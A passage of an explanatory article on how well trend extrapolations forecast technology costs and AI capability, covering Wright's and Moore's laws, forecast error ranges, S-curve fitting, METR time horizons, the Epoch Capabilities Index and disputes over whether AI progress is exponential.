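In a backtest, a researcher picks a date in the past, fits a curve to the data available by then, and compares the forecast with what happened next. Researchers have backtested collections of about 50 to 120 technologies. Simple exponential trends in cost have forecast fairly well, with errors that grow at a roughly predictable rate as the forecasts extend further ahead. More elaborate rules have added little accuracy. But most of the technologies in these collections succeeded, so the tests are a better guide to how fast progress continues than to whether it stops.

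### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters use "Moore's law" for more than transistor counts. In its general form, it says that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. The main rival is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production. It says that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production, the total quantity ever made, doubles:

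Moore: cost = B·e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B·x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is cumulative production, and B, m and w are constants. If w is 0.38, for example, each doubling of x cuts the cost by 23%.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. The researchers fitted each law to the early part of a record, forecast the later years, and repeated this from every possible starting date. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecasts from either law were typically off by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of nearly 3 after twenty.

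Error rates varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. One law that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

Moore's and Wright's laws were almost equally accurate because production usually grew exponentially while costs fell exponentially. If cumulative production x grows exponentially at a rate g and cost falls exponentially at a rate m, cost is proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues' database had too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially to tell the two laws apart.

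Solar power may soon provide a case where Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts. In the past, cumulative production of solar panels grew at about 32% a year, and both laws implied that costs would fall by about 12% a year. If production growth drops to 10% a year, Wright's law implies a cost decline of only 4% a year, while Moore's law still implies 12%. Forecasters now expect annual installations to stay flat, which would eventually slow cumulative growth to 10% a year.

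### From a trend line to a range

A trend line gives one number for each future year and no indication of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error should be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage raises a price, later prices start from the new level instead of returning to the old trend. A forecaster should therefore extend the trend from the latest price. Farmer and Lafond report that this method was more accurate on average than using a fitted line, especially over short periods.

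Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and wants to predict the cost τ years ahead. Her error has two sources:

- Future shocks add up. Over τ years, they contribute a variance of K²τ.
- The estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, which contributes K²τ²/m.

The variance of the forecast error is therefore

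K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals m, the number of yearly changes in the record. If someone forecasts further ahead than their record goes back, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend. With ten years of changes and a 20-year horizon, the variance is three times what it would be if they knew the trend exactly. A short record also gives a poor estimate of the volatility K, which further increases the true uncertainty.

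Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of cost data. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as expected.

They explained the gap by supposing that shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. A correlation parameter θ of 0.63 matched the size of the errors at nearly all horizons. However, they chose that value to fit the errors, and estimates from the individual cost records averaged only about 0.25. The test is therefore better evidence of how errors grow than of why they are so large.

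Longer records improved the forecasts, at least up to the 16 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail. There was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons of more than 11 years.

Their forecast for solar panels shows how to turn a trend into a range. A panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The previous 33 yearly changes gave μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17:

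1. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or about $0.15.
2. Without correlated shocks, the variance is K² × (17 + 17²/33), or 25.8K².
3. With θ = 0.63, the full formula raises this to 47.4K². The standard deviation is 0.15 × √47.4 = 1.03 on the logarithmic scale.
4. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way. That is 2.02 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of e^2.02 = 7.6.

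The range for 2030 is therefore $0.02 to $1.13, in 2013 dollars. There is about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 will be at or above its 2013 level. The table repeats the calculation for other years, and for a forecaster with the same estimates based on only ten yearly changes. The ranges in the last column are too narrow because they are calculated as if K were known.

| Year | Central forecast | 95% range, 33 changes | 95% range, 10 changes |
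|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 | $0.17 to $1.42 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | $0.05 to $1.73 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | $0.01 to $2.16 |

The central forecast falls by 70% between 2018 and 2030, but the top of the range hardly moves with 33 changes and rises with 10. A planner who needs to be confident that solar panels will be cheap therefore gains little by planning for 2030 instead of 2018.

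### Does knowing production help?

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied the same approach to Wright's law, using 51 technologies. The forecasts used actual future production figures, a large advantage that a real forecaster would not have. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar amount.

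This is because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. If production grows by about 10% a year on average, the growth rate of the running total has only about 5% of the variance of yearly production's growth rate. The total therefore grows at a nearly constant rate, so it adds very little information beyond the date.

The two laws have different implications for policy, however. If production causes costs to fall, a government can make a technology cheaper by subsidising its use. But falling costs may also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues say the causal relationship is not established. They also cite research on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents per year, did not grow exponentially.

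In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used methods backtested on more than 50 technologies to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). They concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars. The backtests support the cost forecasts for a given amount of deployment, but the estimated savings also depend partly on whether deploying a technology faster would make it cheaper, which the backtests do not test.

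Later work from the same Oxford institute suggests that some costs will not keep falling exponentially. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) reports forecasts that the cost of wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while the cost of solar power will fall to between $3 and $15 by 2050 and possibly further later.

### Which S-curve forecasts best?

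*Technological forecasting models and their applications in capital recovery*, an Iowa State University dissertation, compared the forecasts of six sigmoid growth models on 22 historical cases of technological growth and ten cases of telephone companies replacing their switching equipment. How well a model fitted the data was only weakly related to how well it forecast.

In a larger comparison, *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam tested 17 models on the spread of telephones in 15 countries, scoring the forecasts against the last 10 or 11 years of each record. In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), they divided 29 models into three classes according to when the inflection point occurs. In tests on simulated data, they found it easier to identify a suitable class than the best model, so they combined forecasts from several models. This makes the forecast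 less dependent on one arbitrary choice of model, but it cannot correct an error that all the models share.

In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that standard fits can underestimate the ceiling even when the data cover 30% of the curve.

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, got much better results by using data from other technologies. They collected adoption records for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that the curves had very similar shapes. Because the growth was asymmetric, they used a flexible curve from the Richards family, which outperformed popular alternatives in backtests. Its central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual figure, even when they were made decades ahead and the technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level.

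That is impressive, because at 5% the technology still has to grow 20-fold. But Wagenvoort selected only technologies with a complete S-curve, so they were all already known to have grown and levelled off, which a forecaster can't know about a new technology. The ranges for technologies that are still growing are also wide. Wagenvoort and colleagues estimate with 90% probability that solar power will supply between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours in 2050. The version in Wagenvoort's thesis has almost the same central estimate but a wider range, from 13,000 to 470,000.

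### Damped trends

A damped trend is a compromise between extending growth at its current rate and choosing a ceiling. The forecaster assumes that growth continues but that each year's rate is a fixed fraction, φ, of the previous year's. If the logarithm of a quantity is now changing by b a year, the total change over the next h years is

b·(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

This sum approaches bφ/(1 − φ) from below. With φ = 0.9, all future progress equals nine years of progress at the current rate. A Gompertz curve is one whose proportional growth rate shrinks by a constant factor each year, so a damped trend in logarithms is a Gompertz curve with a ceiling that depends on φ.

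Long-range forecasts depend heavily on φ. In the solar example, the central forecast for 2030 is $0.15 without damping, $0.20 with φ = 0.98 and $0.39 with φ = 0.9.

Damped trends have a good record in general forecasting competitions. In the M3 competition, published by Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon in 2000, they had lower average errors than undamped trends across 3,003 series. But most of those series came from business and economics, and no forecast went more than six years ahead. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts were slightly optimistic beyond 11 years, which suggests that some damping might help with technology costs too. The evidence is too weak to determine how much, but φ = 0.9 would imply a far sharper slowdown than they found.

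### Survivors and sudden stops

Researchers can only backtest technologies with years of data, and people rarely keep records of products that fail. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published studies of experience curves, and they warn of a strong sample bias. Baumgartner, Way and colleagues list biased data selection, overfitting and ad hoc assumptions as common faults in energy forecasting (*The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*).

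Farmer and Lafond also chose their 53 technologies with hindsight, using each full record to drop 13 others whose improvement was not statistically significant. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data. A forecaster working partway through that record could not have known to leave it out. The test therefore measures how well the method forecasts technologies that did improve.

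The sample is also less varied than its number of forecasts might suggest. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of those records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book and end just before the oil crisis, which raised energy and raw material costs for the whole chemical industry. Farmer and Lafond allowed for overlap between forecasts of the same technology, but a shock that affects many technologies at once would make their results less certain than if the 53 histories were independent.

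Sudden stops are even harder to test. Farmer and Lafond say their data include several clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. However, many of the records are only 15 or 20 years long, so a rare break has little time to appear.

Their formula gives a long halt a low probability. For a technology that improves at 35% a year, with a 30-year record and the volatility they found typical for that rate, the chance of no net improvement over the next ten years is about 0.6%. Even if all 53 technologies were like this, the expected number of such halts would be only about 0.3, so the data can't be used to check whether 0.6% is right.

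### Tests of capability

Most of these backtests concern cost or adoption, and the results may not carry over to performance. Sood and colleagues tested their Step And Wait model and eight others on the performance of 25 technologies in six markets. They found that Moore's law did not hold for every technology, even within a single market. An exponential may therefore be a safer assumption for the cost of an established product than for the performance of a single design.

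*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tests a different kind of forecast, the chance that the best available level of a product capability will rise in a given year. A model using four measures of past advances made 2,393 predictions for the years 2005 to 2023. In most of those years, adding 20 indicators of the products on the market made the model worse at ranking capabilities by their chance of advancing. The added indicators also made the higher predicted probabilities overconfident.

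For AI, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares forecasts based on release date with those based on training computation. This resembles comparing Moore's law with Wright's, since one forecast uses time and the other uses an input. The test divides models into four groups, fits curves to the earlier groups and predicts the benchmark scores of the best models in the next one. The most accurate method used the release date to predict a general capability score, and that score to predict the benchmark result. Its typical error was 8 percentage points, compared with 10.5 when training computation replaced the release date. Without the intermediate score, forecasts from computation were slightly more accurate than forecasts from date, with errors of 12 and 12.5 points. There were few leading models to test, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

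## How much does the shape of the curve depend on what is measured?

The same progress can appear as a sigmoid, a straight line or an exponential, depending on the scale a researcher chooses. This is rarely a problem for costs, which have natural units such as dollars per watt. AI ability has no natural unit, so researchers have to build a scale before they can draw a curve.

The table shows an imaginary series of AI systems that improve steadily for six years. The test consists of tasks that each take a skilled person 64 minutes. The index is a general score, set to 100 at the start. The time horizon, a measure from METR, is the length of task that a system completes half the time.

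| Year | Test score | Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 100 | 1 minute |
| 1 | 8% | 110 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 23% | 120 | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 50% | 130 | 64 minutes |
| 4 | 77% | 140 | 4.3 hours |
| 5 | 92% | 150 | 17 hours |
| 6 | 97% | 160 | 68 hours |

The test score follows a logistic curve, the index rises in a straight line, and the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling every six months. Yet all three columns describe the same systems. Anyone who knows the formulas can calculate each column from either of the others.

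### Why test scores level off

A score out of 100 cannot rise above 100, so the scores in the table must level off even if the underlying ability keeps growing. A harder test, with tasks that take 17 hours, would produce the same S-curve two years later. A forecaster could fit a sigmoid to the scores and correctly predict when systems will master this test, but the fit would not be evidence of a limit to their abilities.

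The same results follow an exponential curve if the forecaster plots the ratio of successes to failures, as Fisher and Pry did with market shares. In the table, that ratio grows 3.3-fold every year, from 0.03 to 37. Percentages also make progress near the top of the scale look smaller than it is. The rise from 92% to 97% reflects as much improvement as the rise from 23% to 50%.

A score that stalls well below the maximum is more informative. If several generations of AI systems stay at 70%, the remaining tasks may need an ability that the systems lack. But the answer key may be wrong for some of the questions, so someone has to look at the failures before drawing a conclusion.

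### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon as a way to express AI ability in units that people understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
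2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
3. Each AI system attempts every task six times. Its own working time doesn't count.
4. For each system, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

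The curve in the fourth step is a logistic regression:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A more capable system has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose a system has α = 3.6 and β = 0.6. Its 50% time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The formula gives it a 77% chance of success on 16-minute tasks and a 23% chance on 4.3-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is 13 minutes, about a fifth of the 50% one. If its successor has α = 4.2, the 50% time horizon doubles to 128 minutes, while success on 64-minute tasks rises only from 50% to 65%.

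This logistic curve is a function of task length, not time, so it doesn't imply a ceiling on progress. METR's regression doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't assume exponential growth over time. But the last step converts α/β to a time horizon by taking an exponential, so if α/β rises by the same amount every year, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals.

The same thing happens with a simple count of tasks solved. Suppose task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 17 hours, a range of ten doublings. Each additional 10% of tasks solved then roughly doubles the time horizon. If the score climbs by 10 percentage points a year, it rises in a straight line, while the time horizon calculated from it doubles every year.

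METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its results varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the system can work unsupervised for two hours. Nor can a system reach a long horizon by repeating short tasks. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

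### How exact are the hours?

The human times are uncertain because about four people typically attempt each task, and for 29% of the tasks METR has no valid human timing and uses an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

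The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every time horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks went to more capable people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

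A time horizon has no maximum, but it also becomes hard to measure once a system solves nearly every task in the suite, because the estimate then depends on a handful of the longest tasks. Saturation, which would flatten a percentage score, instead makes the range around the time horizon very wide. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Within weeks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that system a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

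### Equal multiples can hide unequal progress

METR's regression assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, tests this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replace log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve:

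ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can bend, but it cannot fall as tasks get longer.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a 30-minute task in this suite is on average barely harder than a 2-minute one, so a small gain in ability can take a system from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

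To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their curve was more accurate than a straight line on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the most capable systems, so the correction mainly affects the part of the trend around GPT-4.

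Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability, α, without converting it into hours. After they rescaled it, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart on a logarithmic scale. METR's chart is therefore close to a plot of steadily rising test performance, with the axis labeled in hours.

This matters for extrapolation because the longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If week-long tasks are only a little harder for AI than day-long ones, time horizons will jump even though ability is improving at the same pace as before. If they are much harder, time horizons will stall despite that same improvement.

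Human time may be a poor predictor of difficulty in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that human time correlated only weakly with AI success when METR tried to extend the method to video understanding. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of job tasks.

### An index without a unit

The research group Epoch AI takes a different approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines the results of many tests and does not tie them to human time. The model behind it is

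score = σ(a·(C − D))

where C is the capability of the AI system, D is the difficulty of the test, a is how sharply the test separates weaker systems from stronger ones, and σ is the logistic function. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together. Two systems that never took the same test can still go on one scale if other systems link their tests. When systems reach the maximum on an old test, harder ones extend the scale, so the index need not level off as a single score must.

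But the scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI has to set both by convention. Adding 50 to every C and every D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every a. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra ranks higher, but because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that it is 1.2% more capable.

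The ranking also depends on the choice of tests. Astra scores a record 170 on the maths-only version of the index, but on the software engineering version it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Test designers usually write new tests that current systems can partly solve. If most of the new tests involve maths and code, the index will rise faster for systems whose developers concentrated on those subjects.

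No measure of general capability has a natural vertical scale. Test results show fairly reliably which of two systems is better, but not how much better. Squaring every score on an index, or taking its logarithm or exponential, keeps the systems in the same order but changes the shape of the trend. The distances between systems on the ECI depend on the assumption that scores on every test follow the same logistic form. A different assumption could fit the results about as well but give different distances.

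Hours are a unit of time rather than ability. A problem slightly beyond someone's skills can take that person many times as long as an easier one, so human time may grow exponentially with difficulty. In that case, steady progress in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons. Cotra puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. It would be odd to treat ability as proportional to hours, because the step between those two versions would then be larger than all the progress in AI before it.

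Nobody can answer "Is AI ability growing exponentially?" until someone specifies the scale. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by asking when a definite result will occur, such as an AI system completing half of all week-long programming tasks in a particular suite, or a test score passing 90%. These questions can be answered without deciding what ability is. Time is a sensible scale for questions about labour, because employers pay for work by the hour, but only if the tasks in the suite resemble the work.

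### From tests to work

METR warns that its test results often don't carry over to real jobs. People who take its tests know nothing about the project beforehand, so a task that takes them eight hours may take much less time for an employee who knows the code. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program checked it.

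AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for complex code that runs finished models. An equal mix of those two jobs would give an average of 52%, and three monitoring jobs for every coding job would give about 66%. The average can therefore change when researchers delegate different work, even if the agents stay the same.

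An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), had announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern". The report defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition and still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, because the definition sets no success rate.

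In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) criticizes the best-known forecasts by comparing them with internal 80% time horizons from OpenAI and Google. Forecasters estimate these horizons by converting ECI scores into METR time horizons. For the same models, the converted estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The estimates from *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114 times the internal figures, respectively.

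A separate comparison used the most capable systems available on 1 September 2026. The conversion gave an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

A constant gap would push back the forecast dates without changing the shape of the curve. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of about 20 months if the time horizon doubles every four months. Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the forecasts have the wrong growth rate as well as the wrong starting point.

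### The replies to Naam

One of the three objections from Naam's critics is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert. This objection has some merit. The conversion extends to time horizons that METR's old suite could not measure reliably, and it magnifies small differences because it is exponential. If five index points corresponded to one doubling, for example, the six-point difference between Astra's maths and software scores would change its estimated time horizon by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would still explain only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

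Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare those two companies with the best systems anywhere, but not the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with estimates for the same models. Naam could not test the objection directly because Anthropic has not released comparable data.

The most serious objection is that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. METR's suite contains few impossible tasks, because people have completed most of the tasks in it. Real research includes experiments that cannot work and bugs that are not where the researcher thinks they are. The system in the earlier example had a 50% time horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 13 minutes. Suppose 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the system must succeed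 on 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% time horizon falls to less than 3 minutes. Its 50% time horizon falls only to 42 minutes. If 20% or more of the tasks are impossible, it has no 80% time horizon.

OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. That is about 11 times the 80% time horizon implied by Naam's ratios, compared with only five times in the example without impossible tasks. This does not prove the explanation, because tasks that vary widely in difficulty for other reasons would have a similar effect. A fair test would compare the agents with human researchers on the same tasks, since people cannot complete impossible ones either.

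The choice of 80% also affects the apparent rate of growth. With the slope from the earlier example (β = 0.6), the rise from 23% to 46% between March and October means that OpenAI's 50% time horizon more than tripled in seven months. That is close to a doubling every four months, in contrast to the slow growth that Naam found at 80%. A steeper assumed slope would give slower growth. But reliability and reach can improve at different rates, so the same records can support both a fast curve and a slow one. An employer who cannot check the agents' work should care more about the 80% figure, while someone who can easily discard failures may care more about the 50% one.

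### Tasks that need judgment

METR has started to measure work that a program cannot easily score. In June 2026, it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested before had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when AI systems designed new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than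 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results are consistent with how developers train the systems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in maths and programming. Those subjects are also the easiest to write tests for, so a trend in test scores may overstate progress on work that is slow or hard to check. However, two judgment tasks are a small sample. Like any bounded score, a count of useful evaluations could also hide a great deal of progress, because it stays at zero until systems are good enough to produce one.

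Epoch AI found a similar gap with tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two have nearly the same ECI score.

Researchers can also measure how much time a better system saves people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The group with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measure has a natural unit, hours, and includes the human judgment that METR's automatic tests leave out. So far it covers only one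 task, chosen partly because a computer can time the result.

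## Is AI capability growing exponentially or levelling off?

Most of this dispute concerns one chart, METR's plot of time horizons against the release dates of leading AI models. METR interprets the growth as exponential. In February 2026 three researchers fitted a sigmoid to the same data and concluded that growth had passed its inflection point. Later models have time horizons far above the level at which that sigmoid flattens, and also above the exponential trend that METR first published, so neither curve forecast them well.

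### From seven months to about four

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The paper predicted that within five years AI systems could automate many software tasks that take a person a month. A working month is about 167 hours, or 200 times 50 minutes. Growing 200-fold takes 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years at seven months each.

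The paper also mentioned that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's later estimates support this.

| Published | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | – | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

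The last row refers to the update by Kinniment and colleagues. Its figure comes from the news site The Information, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The same report puts recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at tasks that take a person about a work week. A doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the January estimate for models since 2023 but longer than the one for models since 2024. The successive estimates therefore show faster growth than in 2019–2022, but the doubling time has not shortened with every update.

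Part of the change in January came from remeasuring old models. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, compared with 131 days on the new ones. METR lowered its time horizon estimate for the first version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320. Between those two models, time horizons doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 on the new ones. About four fifths of the difference comes from GPT-4's lower estimate. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

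The scale also exaggerates growth in 2024, because of the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found. On the new tasks, time horizons rose from about 5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later. They doubled every 80 days, but much of the climb was through the easy stretch. Over the following year, the best time horizon rose to about 12 hours, with Claude Opus 4.6. All of that growth was above the easy stretch, and the doubling time was still only 3.2 months, less than half of METR's original estimate.

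Errors in the human completion times are unlikely to explain the faster growth. ErnestScribbler's check changed the doubling time by less than 10%, far too little to turn four months into seven. If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, which the check could not test, the true growth would be even faster. Growth could also be overstated, because in January METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If its estimates for the other 26 are too high, recent time horizons are too high as well.

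### The case for a sigmoid

Ge, Bastani and Bastani objected that METR had compared its exponential with very few alternatives. METR had mentioned a sigmoid fit with an inflection point far in the future, but had not shown it. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the three researchers fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

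They also proposed an explanation for why growth would level off, in which a model's time horizon depends on two abilities:

time horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability comes from a model's general training. Reasoning ability comes from further training in working through problems step by step, and it is zero for models without that training. Each ability follows its own logistic curve over time, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes.

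The fit puts the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The one for reasoning is on 6 June 2026. On this account, the chart looked exponential because one S-curve followed another. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and present their model as an alternative that deserves equal consideration. Besides the untested assumption that the two abilities multiply, they list several limits: they judged every curve on the same data they used to fit it, their models have more parameters than METR's, and real progress has more than two causes. They gave the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In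 its abstract, they repeat that the inflection point has passed and call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

Ge and colleagues compare five curves by mean squared error. They don't give a unit, but the time horizons only go up to about three hours, so errors of this size must be in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 |
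| Two-part model with logistic curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The single logistic has by far the smallest error, but it is also the only curve fitted to minimise that error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks. The two-part model with exponentials (last row) becomes a plain exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve. Its mean squared error is eight times as large because it was fitted to task success rates instead. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

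### Why the newest models dominate the fit

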